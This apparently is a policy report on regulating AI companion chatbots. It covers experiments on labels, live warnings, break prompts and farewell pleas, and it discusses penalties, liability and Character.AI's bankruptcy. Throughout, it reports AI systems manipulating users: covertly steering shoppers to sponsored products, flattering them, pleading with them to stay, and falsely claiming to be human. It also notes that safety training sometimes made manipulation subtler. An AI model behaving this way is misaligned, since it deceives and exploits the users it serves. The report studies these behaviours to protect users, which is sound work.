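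Campos-Castillo and Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee also warn that reminders could hurt users. A user who feels she has nobody else may be distressed to hear that her one companion isn't real, and in the worst case might want to leave this reality to join it. UWM's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* quotes Campos-Castillo as saying that a young person who died by suicide had expressed such a wish in a final message. The researchers think the risk depends on the subject of the conversation, and that reminders could hurt people seeking relief from loneliness, among others.

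This argument draws on related research, and one message cannot show that a reminder would have made things worse. Campos-Castillo also suggests that reminders might increase dependency, because users who know they are talking to software still confide in it, and confiding deepens attachment. The German experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since students who thought their partner was an AI wrote shorter answers. Still, the worry about lonely users is serious enough to affect how a law schedules reminders. An operator could give the notice at the start and answer truthfully whenever users ask if they are talking to an AI, but offer crisis help instead of the scheduled reminder when someone is talking about suicide.

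### Labels on sponsored products

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the shopping experiments in which few people noticed that an assistant was steering them. The researchers asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to choose a book from a large catalogue. Participants could keep the book or exchange it for a dollar. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a shopper choosing at random would pick a sponsored one 20% of the time.

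| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Average accuracy at spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22% | 3% |
| Assistant that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 27% | 4% |
| Assistant told to promote sponsored books | 61% | 18% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% | 35% |
| Assistant told to promote them without being noticed | 41% | 10% |

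The warning and labels nearly doubled people's accuracy at spotting the promotion, but sponsored choices fell by only about six percentage points. That fall could be due to chance, as the figures are compatible with anything from no change to a fall of about 12 points. The rate of sponsored choices was 34 points lower with assistants that were not told to persuade.

When Salvi and colleagues later revealed which books were sponsored, the share of shoppers keeping their book fell by about five percentage points, and it fell just as much among those who had been shown the labels. Some shoppers who picked a sponsored book despite the label may simply have liked it, but others had apparently not taken the label in. The sponsored books were no worse than the others on average, so the experiment measured steering, not financial loss.

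A label on the running shoes would therefore help the woman with the bad knee, but only a little. She would learn about the payment, and a regulator could check for the label, but the assistant could still argue for the sponsor's brand. A law that also banned operators from instructing assistants to favour sponsors would probably protect her better.

### The AI Watchdog experiment

Software that monitors the conversation can also warn the user. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built AI Watchdog, an animated dog that sits beside a chat window and barks when a separate language model detects a dark pattern. The dog names the suspected tactic and asks the user a question about the reply, but leaves the decision to her.

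In August 2026, researchers reported a trial with 150 American adults, 30 in each of five groups. Everyone planned a week in Paris with a chatbot and then researched a work presentation on social media. The chatbot's 28 replies included ten planted manipulations, two of each type: flattery, biased recommendations, claims of human experience, unrequested topics added to an answer, and harmful advice. In one, it praised a hotel as "a boutique gem" and described a cheaper, better-rated hotel nearby in one flat sentence. Participants made a choice after each manipulation, and the researchers counted how often they went along with the chatbot. Participants could also flag any message they found suspicious.

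| Protection | Choices that followed the chatbot's steer | Manipulative replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing on dark patterns beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of a manipulative message | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Live warning that the user could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Live warning that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissible warning clearly reduced how often people followed the chatbot. Half the people without protection chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who got this warning. Requiring a written reply added no detectable benefit, although the difference between the two live warnings could be due to chance. The briefings may have helped too, but groups of 30 are too small to tell.

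People who got the dismissible warning resisted manipulation more than people without protection, but they flagged about as few replies and later reported no greater awareness of manipulation. Some may have seen no point in flagging a reply that the warning had already flagged. A regulator who judged warnings by how many users reported manipulation would have missed the benefit.

The warnings had drawbacks. In the group that could dismiss them, the dog barked at about nine of the ten replies per person that contained planted manipulation, but also at about four that did not. It therefore interrupted nearly half of the chatbot's replies, and almost a third of its alarms were false, though a few of these may have caught unplanned manipulation. The proportion of false alarms would be much higher in ordinary use. If one reply in 100 were manipulative and the dog made errors at the same rate,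 about 96% of its alarms would be false, and users would soon learn to ignore it. The researchers did not measure how much mental effort the warnings required.

A watchdog also reduces users' privacy, because it has to read every message. In the trial, the messages went to a model that the researchers hosted. Poonsiriwong and colleagues want future versions to run on the user's device, partly because a company that monitored conversations could learn which users are easiest to steer.

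The results are also weak evidence about harm, because nobody had to stay in the worse hotel and accepting a suggestion after a compliment is not always a mistake. The reported results cover only choices after planted manipulations, so it is unclear whether the barking also put people off good advice. A live warning might help the man with the restaurant plan, who may not realise that the assistant is flattering him. It would be less help to someone whose companion begs her to stay, since she can already see what it is doing.

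### Break prompts and time limits

California will require break prompts, which leave the user free to continue, and time limits, which end the session, for children who use companion chatbots. Both are aimed at long sessions, but attachment can grow in short ones. In the month-long British trial by Kirk and colleagues, people talked to the AI for five to ten minutes each weekday, or at most about three and a half hours in total. Neither a prompt after three hours of continuous use nor California's limit of an hour at a time would have taken effect. Time limits are still worth having if they protect a child's sleep or homework.

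China has tried national time limits on video games. From November 2019, companies could let under-18s play for only an hour and a half on ordinary days and three hours on public holidays. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) examined seven billion hours of play recorded by Unity, whose software many games use. It defined heavy play as more than four hours a day, six days a week. In an average week, 0.77% of accounts met that definition before the rule and 0.88% after it. Heavy play did not fall either when China cut the allowance in September 2021 to one hour on Fridays, weekends and holidays.

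The researchers do not think the rule backfired, because heavy play rose at least as much in several other countries over the same weeks. They think the most plausible explanation is that the rule was ineffective. Children may have borrowed adults' accounts, and small developers may have ignored the rule.

However, the data did not include players' ages, and most players were probably adults. Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of playtime on its games in September 2020. If minors made up the same share of heavy players in the Unity data, a rule that stopped all of them from playing heavily would have lowered the overall rate of heavy play only from 0.77% to about 0.72%, much less than it ordinarily changed from week to week. The study is therefore good evidence that the rule did not transform gaming in China as a whole, but weak evidence about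 its effect on children.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time*, surveyed 459 rural adolescents and reached the opposite conclusion. Among the 151 whose first answers suggested addiction, reported play fell from 3.5 to 2.6 hours a week over a year, and their average addiction score dropped below the survey's threshold. But the survey doesn't settle the question either, because it had no comparison group and began in the same month as the stricter limit. People selected for unusually high scores also tend to score lower the next time, whatever happens in between.

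The gaming research is most useful as a warning that children may evade limits. A child who reaches the limit on one companion app can use a parent's account or open another app, and many small operators offer them. According to research that Yang and colleagues cite, Chinese minors tended to turn to short videos when they could not play games. Neither study shows what happens to a child who has no way around the limit. Unlike a limit on games, a limit on companions might cut a child off while she is confiding something serious, so the law should let the chatbot finish directing her to help.

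### Removing pleas and rewards

The evidence for removing farewell pleas is more direct. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, people left much sooner when their AI companion didn't plead with them to stay. The experiments don't show whether removing the pleas improves sleep or friendships over a year.

Operators may lose less than they fear by removing the pleas, because manipulative replies to goodbyes also made people more inclined to criticise the app to others and to think its maker legally liable. But operators would still have a commercial reason to hint that the companion has more to say. Flourish, the one app in the study that never manipulated people who said goodbye, sold no premium extras and belonged to a company with a legally stated public purpose.

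A companion doesn't have to be cold to avoid pleading. In the British trial, people could choose to say goodbye to their AI at the end. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers' overreliance on companions, recommends letting conversations end naturally and never expressing jealousy, neediness or distress when a user leaves. These are design proposals, but they fit the experimental results.

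The case for removing unpredictable rewards rests mainly on plausibility. Psychologists have long known that people and animals repeat an action more persistently when its rewards come at random, as they do with slot machines. That finding doesn't show how much less a child would use a companion app without such rewards. An operator could measure this by switching the rewards off for a random half of its users.

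### Training against flattery

Training against sycophancy can help users only if it reduces the assistant's flattery and if less flattery is better for them. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues are good evidence that less flattery is better, at least in advice about quarrels.

Developers can also reduce flattery, at least on tests. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers to fewer than 6% of prompts written to provoke them, down from 14.5% for an earlier model. Long conversations may not show the same improvement. In experiments with simulated users, Williams, Carroll and colleagues found that extra safety training sometimes made manipulation subtler. Developers should therefore test a retrained model on conversations unlike those it was trained on, including some with users who are especially easy to influence.

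Training against flattery could also make an assistant too critical. An assistant that finds fault with every plan would score well on a test for flattery but might talk the man out of a good restaurant plan. A fair test would include sound plans and check that the assistant still approves of them.

### Limits on memory

In the British trial, the AI's memory had little effect on people's attachment to it, even though they noticed the difference. They rated its memory at 84 out of 100 when it had access to their earlier conversations and 33 when it did not. Even without that access, people using the friendly versions rated the AI 13 points more personalised than people using the cold versions did.

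Memory limits may still be worth having for privacy. The paper on teenagers recommends letting users decide what the chatbot remembers. That would suit a pupil who wants her chatbot tutor to remember she is dyslexic, but it would give less protection to a child who never opens the settings.

### Harm from changing a familiar companion

Changing a product can hurt people who are already attached to it. De Freitas and his co-authors note that some users reacted with something like grief when Replika removed erotic role-play. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of users' posts about losing a companion, describes strongly attached people who experienced a new model version as their companion's permanent death. Less attached users tended to see a safety upgrade as a temporary glitch. Users reacted similarly when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and the company restored the older model for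 paying users within days.

These reactions are a reason to introduce changes carefully, not to keep manipulative features. An operator could give new users the safer version immediately and warn existing users before changing a character they know. Removing a companion's guilt trips at bedtime should also disturb people less than replacing its whole personality.

### A trial that could settle the matter

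Experiments with adults have tested labels, live warnings, warmth, memory and chatbots' pleas to stay when users say goodbye, but mostly over minutes or weeks. The case for recurring reminders and break prompts depends more on plausibility than on experimental evidence. The most useful trial would compare these protections in a real companion app over at least six months.

The operator could randomly assign new users to one of four versions: the ordinary app, the app with reminders and break prompts, the app without pleas to stay or exaggerated affection, and the app with both sets of changes. Independent researchers would measure how long people stay after saying goodbye and how often they have to repeat it. They would also track sleep, time with friends, loneliness and spending, as well as use of rival apps, so that a user who switched to one would not be counted as a success. A trial could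 begin with adults and then include teenagers, with their parents' consent and rules for stopping early if one version seemed to cause harm.

A large app could easily recruit enough people for this trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect, a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, researchers need about 1,600 people in each of the four groups, or 6,400 in all. If two thirds dropped out, as in the year-long survey of Character.AI users, they would have to recruit about 19,000. Even a trial this large would miss very rare harms, so operators would still have to investigate serious incidents individually.

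The new state laws take effect at different times, which makes their effects easier to test. New York's ban on unsafe features for minors is due to start on 1 January 2027, so researchers could compare teenagers' use of the same app there and in a state without such a ban, before and after that date. New York has required reminders since November 2025, so the comparison would test the ban and not the reminders. Researchers would need usage data by age group, which the study of Chinese gaming lacked. The comparison would fail if operators made the same changes everywhere at once.

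## Who enforces the rules and with what powers

New York's ban will protect few children unless operators obey it, which depends largely on how likely they are to be caught and how severe the penalty would be.

| Law | Who can act | Maximum penalty or damages |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 companion law | Attorney general | $15,000 per day |
| New York, S9051B | Attorney general | $25,000 per violation, plus damages, refunds and profits |
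| California, SB 243 | Injured users | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| California, SB 1119 | Attorney general and some local prosecutors; children who suffer actual harm | $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation, $15,000 for an intentional one; actual damages in private suits |
| Colorado, HB 26-1263 | Attorney general and district attorneys | $20,000 per violation |
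| EU AI Act, Article 5 | National authorities | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (lower for small and medium-sized companies) |
| EU Digital Services Act | National authorities; the Commission for very large services | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
| EU Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | National authorities; the Commission for infringements across much of the EU | 6% of worldwide annual turnover in Commission cases |

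The Colorado figure comes from Healthier Colorado, which supported the act and says the total has no cap. The figures for SB 1119 come from the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). That text also seems to leave a gap, because it deletes SB 243's special duties towards minors, apparently from 1 January 2027, but most of the duties that replace them do not start until 1 July.

Under the text from the New York State Senate, the state's attorney general can seek penalties, sue an operator that is about to break the law, and ask a court to make an operator give up its profits. That remedy can include destroying unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The FTC has used a similar remedy. A 2022 settlement required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' consent.

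Having to destroy its model could hurt a chatbot company more than a fine. But the wording links a model's destruction to unlawfully obtained data, while most of New York's twelve categories concern what a chatbot writes. If an operator trained a flattering model on lawful data, a court would more likely order the operator to change the model than to destroy it.

### Whether injured users can sue

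New York's bill originally let injured users sue, but the legislature removed that right. A family there can still bring older claims, such as negligence, but only the attorney general can enforce the ban. The office has limited staff, and a future attorney general may care less about chatbots.

Other states let users enforce the law directly. California's SB 243 requires an "injury in fact" but guarantees a minimum sum, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243*. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that Washington's and Oregon's companion chatbot laws also allow private suits, and Oregon's sets damages in advance. Fixed damages make small cases worth bringing, but they also give lawyers a reason to sue over technical mistakes that hurt nobody.

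SB 1119 takes a middle course by letting a child sue only over actual harm, and only for breaches of certain duties, such as the default settings and the measures against listed behaviours. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress, and financial loss must exceed $1,000. A 16-year-old whose companion chatbot once begged her to stay could not sue over that alone. A 17-year-old who lost $5,000 on a food stall after excessive praise from an assistant might have a case, if the assistant counts as a companion chatbot. A child who bought a sponsor's $150 running shoes would have to leave the matter to a prosecutor.

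This division makes sense as long as prosecutors bring the cases left to them. Families have good reason to sue over serious injuries, while one official can act for thousands of children who each lost a little sleep.

### How to count violations

When a law sets fixed damages but doesn't make clear how to count violations, potential liability can become very large, as it did under Illinois's biometric privacy law. In 2023 the state's supreme court held that the burger chain White Castle could face a separate claim each time it scanned an employee's finger without proper consent. White Castle estimated that damages for about 9,500 workers could exceed $17 billion. The legislature amended the law the following year to limit each person to a single recovery.

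New York's law does not specify whether violations are counted by reply, child or feature, which matters because chatbots produce so many replies. According to Bill Sponsor, a House version of Colorado's bill treated each unlawful output as a separate violation, with a penalty of $5,000. Colorado's general consumer law instead counts violations by consumer or transaction.

Suppose a companion app has 10,000 child users in each of the three states and pleads with each child once a week for a year, for a total of 520,000 pleas per state. The company earns $40 million a year worldwide.

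| Law and method of counting | Calculation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| New York, one violation per plea | 520,000 × $25,000 | $13 billion |
| New York, one violation per child | 10,000 × $25,000 | $250 million |
| New York, one violation for the whole feature | 1 × $25,000 | $25,000 |
| California SB 1119, one negligent violation | 10,000 × $5,000 | $50 million |
| California SB 1119, one intentional violation | 10,000 × $15,000 | $150 million |
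| Colorado, House version, per output | 520,000 × $5,000 | $2.6 billion |
| Colorado, $20,000 per child | 10,000 × $20,000 | $200 million |
| Digital Fairness Act, Commission case | 6% × $40 million | $2.4 million |

A court is unlikely to order a company of this size to pay $13 billion, because judges often set penalties well below the maximum and the US Constitution forbids excessive fines. But the range from $25,000 to $13 billion makes it hard for an honest operator to estimate its risk, and it strengthens the state's position in settlement talks.

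California's method is the most sensible, because the penalty grows with the number of children affected and nobody has to count replies. The European fine scales with the company's size, so a company with $40 billion in revenue could owe $2.4 billion. But the small app might earn more from the pleas than it would pay in fines. New York can address that problem by taking the profits from a violation.

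### Who answers for another company's model

Character.AI once developed its own models but later cut costs by adapting open-weight models, which anyone can download. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports this, citing press coverage of a court declaration by the company's chief executive.

New York and California hold the operator responsible in such cases. That is usually fair, because the operator writes the system prompt, chooses the model and can test the result. But a small operator may be unable to retrain a rented model that flatters children. It can still filter the replies, switch suppliers or negotiate a contract that makes the developer cover its losses. An operator that downloads a free model may have nobody to negotiate with.

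The *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), proposed in the U.S. Senate by Ed Markey, would require only the deployer, the company that offers the chatbot, to tell minors that the chatbot is not human. Both deployers and developers would have to leave out features such as unprompted messages and rewards for time spent. An operator that substantially modifies an open-weight model would count as both. The original developer would be responsible only if it knew, or circumstances fairly implied, that a user was a minor. A laboratory seldom knows who is using a model it published a year ago, so it would usually not be responsible. The People-First bill, which has broader liability, would be more likely to hold the laboratory liable.

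A law about services can do little when a teenager runs an open-weight AI companion on his own computer, because there may be no operator.

New York's law also requires courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they purposely and unreasonably arranged their structure to avoid liability, such as by putting a chatbot in a subsidiary with no money, and this would frustrate recovery. The law is less clear about executives' liability. It defines a "responsible party" to include individuals who control an operator's compliance, but no other provision uses the term.

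### How a regulator would find violations

New York's attorney general must run a website for complaints. California's attorney general has until January 2028, six months after the main duties begin, to create a reporting system, although operators that admit children must accept outside reports from the start. Complaints will probably cover the worst incidents and some obvious pleas from assistants, but most flattery will go unreported because users rarely notice it.

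Investigators can use cheap test accounts to find problems that nobody has reported. When two consumer groups tested Character.AI, a chatbot posing as a therapist promised that "Anything you share here stays just between you and me". State attorneys general described this test to the bankruptcy court handling the sale of the company's assets, which included users' chats (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). Under S9051B, an investigator wouldn't need to pose as a child, because anyone who skips the age check must get the restricted version.

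Regulators who test a companion chatbot with a new account cannot see how it treats someone who has confided in it every night for a year. They could learn this from the operator's logs, but reading them exposes the private conversations of people who have done nothing wrong. Removing names does little to protect a user who has described her job, town and divorce. In a copyright case, a federal court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, although the dispute had nothing to do with most of the users.

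A regulator could reduce the intrusion by having the operator run an approved program that counts pleas and returns only totals. Investigators could then check the count by reading a small sample on the operator's premises.

California requires an operator to keep the relevant records for at least three years if it warns a parent that a child is in imminent danger, or learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the assistant. Those records could decide a family's lawsuit. The requirement also prevents a child who survives from having the conversations erased during that time.

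Independent auditors could examine such evidence on the public's behalf, but existing operators in California have until 2029 to complete their first audits. Business groups objected to an earlier version of the bill in CalChamber's *CalChmaber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026), arguing that the market for AI audits was insufficient and that audits could expose sensitive business information. The final law lets operators restrict auditors' note-taking and copying, which protects trade secrets but makes the auditors' work harder to check later.

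Sometimes only an employee can reveal that a company intended its AI companion to plead with users, and in California proof of intent triples the maximum penalty. Neither S9051B nor SB 1119 offers whistleblowers a reward or special protection, although California's labour code already protects employees who report legal violations to the authorities. Legislators could add a reward like the one in American securities law, under which whistleblowers receive 10% to 30% of the money collected in large cases.

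### The record so far

The first companion laws, in New York and California, have been in force for about a year. Florida's suit against OpenAI and the one eight states brought in October rely on older or more general laws, so they are little evidence of whether operators obey the companion laws. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, compares California's allegations with Kentucky's claim that Character.AI had subjected residents to an "uncontrolled experiment".

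Phillips, a law professor at the University of Leicester, also asked companions in early November whether they were human. Of the seven chatbots whose answers she quotes, five said they were human, some with qualifications. One on the app Nastia described itself as "fully flesh and blood", and one on Kindroid said it was "born human". Pi, a general conversational assistant, correctly replied that it was an AI.

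These answers don't prove that any operator broke an American law. Phillips works in England. The 2025 laws require a notice from the operator, and that notice can appear on screen while the character below it claims to be human. An Oscar Wilde character is also plainly fictional, even when it calls itself human. But the Nastia reply was a false answer to a direct question, and S9051B would prohibit it if the user were a child in New York.

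Europe's experience with cookies is another reason to expect poor compliance at first. EU data protection law tightened the standard for consent in 2018. Two years later, Midas Nouwens and colleagues examined consent pop-ups on 680 popular British websites and found that only about 12% met minimal legal requirements, such as making it as easy to refuse as to accept. Flattery by an AI assistant is harder to detect than a faulty pop-up, because finding it takes many conversations rather than a few seconds of inspection.

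Large fines can change behaviour. France's data protection authority announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook in January 2022 because their sites made cookies harder to refuse than to accept. Google introduced a "reject all" button that spring.

### When the company cannot pay

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and cited "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Figures relayed by Bot Mutiny suggest that the cost of running its models mattered more than the law. From January to August, computing alone cost about $7 million a month, while the company's total monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million.

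On 2 December the company announced the winning bids in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A firm called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition would pay over $32 million for the platform, and Disney would pay $20 million for certain legal claims and a licence to some of the intellectual property. The court is due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December.

The two bids total about $52 million. Penalties for fewer than 3,500 children would use up that sum at California's maximum for an intentional violation. The company had more than 2.1 million American accounts registered to minors, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

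A state would probably collect much less than that. Bankruptcy generally pauses private lawsuits against the company. A state can continue a consumer protection case, but it has to seek payment alongside other creditors. In a liquidation, penalties rank behind ordinary debts. Character.AI is also trying to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), so the buyer would not inherit most old liabilities.

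States can still influence what happens to the data. In November, 42 attorneys general opposed selling the chat histories without safeguards. The terms announced in December exclude the accounts and data of users under 18, but adults' chats would go to the buyer so that the service can continue. Jones wants the court to establish first whether the company had a right to the data used to build its models. If it did not, destroying the models would be a fitting remedy, but creditors would lose much of what they hope to sell.

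Legislators could make penalties and damages easier to collect by requiring operators of AI companions to carry insurance, as drivers must. Insurers often refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing, so the requirement would help injured families collect damages more than it would help states collect penalties.

### State, federal and foreign law

The duties in different state laws seldom conflict, although the definitions and penalties differ and American operators complain about the inconsistency. For example, California requires operators to keep some records of self-harm, while New York bars a chatbot from using what a child disclosed in an earlier session. An operator can comply with both by storing the records where the chatbot cannot read them. Operators may find it easiest to follow the strictest rule everywhere, which would extend New York's rule to children in other states.

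Congress could override (pre-empt) the state laws, but by early December 2026 it had not done so for chatbots. Zweifel-Keegan describes a bill that cleared a House committee in March and would create a federal standard with disclosures, mental health safeguards and a break after three hours of uninterrupted use. If Congress made that the only standard, children in New York would lose the protection against pleas and flattery that S9051B is about to give them. A federal minimum that let states go further would avoid this.

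In December 2025 the president issued an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and called for federal legislation to override many of them, with an exception for child safety. That exception favours New York's list over any state rule that protects adults. Neither the order nor the FTC's proposed policy statement on altered AI outputs can repeal a state law. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) reports that a federal lawsuit did halt enforcement of Colorado's earlier AI Act, but only because the state was about to replace it.

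The EU is moving towards central enforcement. The Commission can enforce consumer rules itself only if they apply directly, which is the more important reason for turning the 2005 directive into a regulation, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. The Commission would handle widespread infringements "with a Union dimension", which under current rules means harm in at least two thirds of member states that together have at least two thirds of the EU's population. National authorities would still handle a companion app popular only in Austria and Germany. In coordinated cases, those authorities would need the power to fine a company at least 4% of its turnover in the countries concerned.

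The Commission has already used its powers against deceptive design. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly because the site's paid blue ticks misled users about which accounts it had verified.

The rules are harder to enforce against companies abroad. S9051B covers operators outside the state when their users are physically in New York, but a judgment against a foreign company can be difficult to collect. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, has resisted paying fines from several European data protection authorities, and it has little property in their countries for them to seize. A regulator can put more pressure on a foreign companion app by asking Apple and Google to remove it from their stores or card companies to stop processing its subscriptions. A free website that doesn't rely on app stores or card payments would remain available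 to children.
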